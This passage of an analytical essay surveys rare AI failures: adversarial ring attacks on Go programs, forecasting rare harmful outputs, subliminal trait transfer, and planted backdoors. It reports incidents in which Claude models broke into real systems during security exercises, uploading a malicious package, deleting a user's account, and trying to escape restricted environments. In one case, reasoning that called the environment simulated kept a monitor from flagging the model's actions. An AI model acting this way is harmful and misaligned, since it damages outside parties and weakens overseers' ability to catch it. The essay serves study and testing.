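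Knowing that a model fails one question also does little to predict whether it will fail similar ones. When one of the 12 best models failed somewhere in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions, but different models tended to fail the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that question, and 11 on the other three combined. That question is hard for models from different companies, but nobody has found a rule that would have identified it. This is good evidence for the kind of edge case that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. People can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to find such cases, because the categories that people found hardest tended to be easy for the models, and vice versa.

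Other errors are more regular. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Many mathematical errors disappeared when models reasoned for longer. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its chance of sixteen correct answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. On the mathematical tasks, the model already had a general method that worked and needed more computation to apply it, so those failures are not evidence of missing exceptions.

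Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because models had failed them, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and they were not required to get sixteen right in a row.

### Go programs that lose to a ring

Go programs have long been much stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program, trained only to find weaknesses, that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacking program leads KataGo to form a large circular group and then to let that group be captured. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned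 the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A rare failure can have a short description even when the skill does not. Lillicrap and Kording chose Go as their example of a skill that no short list of rules can capture, but the program's failure can be described in one sentence: it misjudges the safety of its own stones when they form a closed ring. From that description, an opponent can learn what to aim for and a novice can learn what to guard against.

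Being able to describe the failure has not been enough to remove it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three repairs. KataGo's developers had made the first by adding positions with such rings to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a version through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to resist. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program. In the table, the amount of search is the number of look-ahead steps the defending program used before each move.

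| Repair | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

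Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring that differed in size, shape or the stones inside. People see little difference between these versions and find them all easy to defend against. The repaired programs learned to beat the versions they had trained on but could not reliably beat others. The gift attack instead led the program to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then kept it from recapturing.

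The repairs did make attacks harder. The new attacker that beat the nine-round program in 81% of games won only 4% of games when that program searched 4,096 steps. However, patching one example after another can also make a weakness harder to describe. "It misjudges rings" described the original program well, but an accurate description of a repaired program has to specify which rings it still misjudges, and nobody has a short rule for that.

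The cause of the failure is also uncertain. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, evaluates whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large groups. The vision transformer also lost, although it does not have that design. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training process, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore such positions.

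The one-sentence description came from a search for ways to beat these programs, which had already been superhuman for years. Nobody derived it from an explanation of how the programs play. It is evidence that a dangerous edge case can have a short description, but it doesn't show that people will find that description before an opponent does.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. The models were also running without the safeguards Anthropic ships with its products.

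In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a credential that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped once it concluded that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. The model then broke into someone else's machine.

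These circumstances were unusual, but Anthropic's explanation is short. The company attributes the incidents to two tendencies: interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing, and pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

This was Anthropic's second explanation. Its first, published in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the first three cases mainly as operational failures, in which Claude seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the simulation. The first explanation was just as short, and it matched what Claude Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning. But it implied that the model would stop if it had good evidence that the systems were real.

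Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the original record after changing what it had seen. Adding stronger signs of a real system just before Claude Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as without those signs. It abandoned its original route to the upload only when it saw an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly attributed only about 1% of the evidence to real systems.

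Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior. A notice that forbade access cut the share of runs in which it acted against the target from 69% to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The two models acted similarly for different reasons, and the shared explanation omits that difference.

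### Whether the explanation would have predicted the incidents

Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both tendencies. In one business test, for example, an earlier model found reasons to take part in price-fixing after calling the practice unethical. Someone with this short description could have expected Claude to go too far in some task, but would not have known from it which task to test. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing did not anticipate the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within the permitted limits.

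After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of such situations and tested eight of its models in them. The first column of results below shows the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action in an exercise like the original ones. The second shows the share in which the model tried to escape a restricted environment during ordinary programming work.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the restricted environment |
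|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. If recklessness were a single quantity that varied from model to model, they should rank the models similarly. Mythos 5 did badly in both, but Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the restricted environment and was third worst in the exercise. In a third scenario, based on an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the company Hugging Face, none of the eight models repeated the attack. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Still, these results suggest that the short explanation predicts little without a description of the situation.

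Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work and found no other cases as serious as the four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, or about one in 69 million. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The behavior therefore seems to have been rare mainly because the circumstances were rare. Those circumstances take only a sentence to describe: an impossible task, unclear limits and an unexpected connection to real systems. Testers who think of the right situation can find such a failure without running 69 million random tests.

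Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the faulty setup cannot be the whole explanation.

A model's explanation can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did because the reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

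### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Some researchers try to estimate how often a rare failure will happen without explaining why it happens. A query that seems safe may still have a small chance of producing a harmful response, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability, p. They measure p by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by taking the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

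These probabilities differ widely between queries, and the highest ones matter most. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the riskiest queries the score should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to a larger number of queries.

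Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by another third. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

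Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

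An error by a factor of 50 would be unacceptable for most purposes, but it is still useful for distinguishing a risk of one in a million from one in a trillion. It also matters whether one looks at the worst query or at all of them. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

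When the method works, two fitted numbers summarize the upper tail of risk across a very large number of queries. The individual failures may have no common explanation, but their frequency can still follow a simple law. However, Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Testing a Go program on ordinary games, for example, would not have revealed its weakness against an opponent who builds rings. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to billions would go well beyond the evidence.

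### Estimating what nobody has observed

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem at ARC. They tested ways to estimate how likely a model is to choose a particular token next when its inputs are drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in transformers with one, two or four layers. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. To find the true probabilities, they ran it 4.3 billion times for each distribution.

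One approach, importance sampling, generates inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) normally and q(x) under the altered distribution, each sampled input that produces the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, suppose one in ten inputs sampled from the altered distribution produces the rare output, and each of those inputs is a million times more likely there than normal. The estimated probability of the rare output under normal conditions is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in ten million.

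The other approach works from the model's internal activity. Wu and Hilton's best version splits the activity for each input into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. In these artificial samples, it can count outputs that never occurred in the real ones.

Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, so no amount of testing could estimate that code's probability. But a very short explanation, that the codes behave like random numbers, is enough to estimate it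 at once.

The same idea might help with the structureless error that undermined Gross and colleagues' proofs. If many small leftover errors act independently, one can estimate how often they will add up to something harmful, instead of assuming the worst case. This estimate is not a guarantee, and it would be badly wrong if the errors were coordinated.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in these estimates. Importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs because it finds no examples. The artificial-sample method tends to overestimate because the two parts are not really independent. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

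Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ could be split into eight stages, each with a one in ten chance, which is easy to measure. The method was more accurate than the artificial-sample method in two of the three small models and about equal in the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older artificial-sample method could perform better because it erred toward overestimates.

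Other researchers have moved on to whole responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model but devotes more of the samples to partly written responses that look informative. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that importance sampling can fail even when it finds many examples. If the altered sampling process almost never produces the responses that account for half of the true risk, most estimates will be about half the right value, while an occasional one will be far too high. An estimator, like a tester, can therefore miss a rare kind of failure by sampling the wrong cases.

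### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A model's outputs may not reveal everything it has learned, even to someone who reads all of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that contained anything besides numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favorite animal, it chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. They got similar results with harmful traits, even after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

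These lists contained enough information about the first model to change the second, yet neither people nor language models could find the trait in the data. Describing the lists as arbitrary numbers would therefore seem complete but would omit that information. This is the strongest evidence so far for a hidden residue, because the part that looks like noise affects a trait that people care about.

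The effect depends on the two models being closely related, and it largely disappeared when they were built on different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if both models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the first model's outputs cannot move the second away from the first, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers are therefore more like small adjustments that only a nearly identical network can use than like a coded message about owls, and a decision tree trained on the same lists would not pick up the preference for owls.

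The trait itself was simple. It can be described in two words, "prefers owls", which fits the earlier evidence for compact dispositions, and a simple question was enough to reveal it. It was harder to explain how the numbers carried the trait. A trait that appears only in rare circumstances is more dangerous, because it could pass through data that looks harmless and then go unnoticed in ordinary tests. In the worst case, even a thorough search may fail. Cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that someone can plant behavior in certain models that no practical test will find without the secret trigger.
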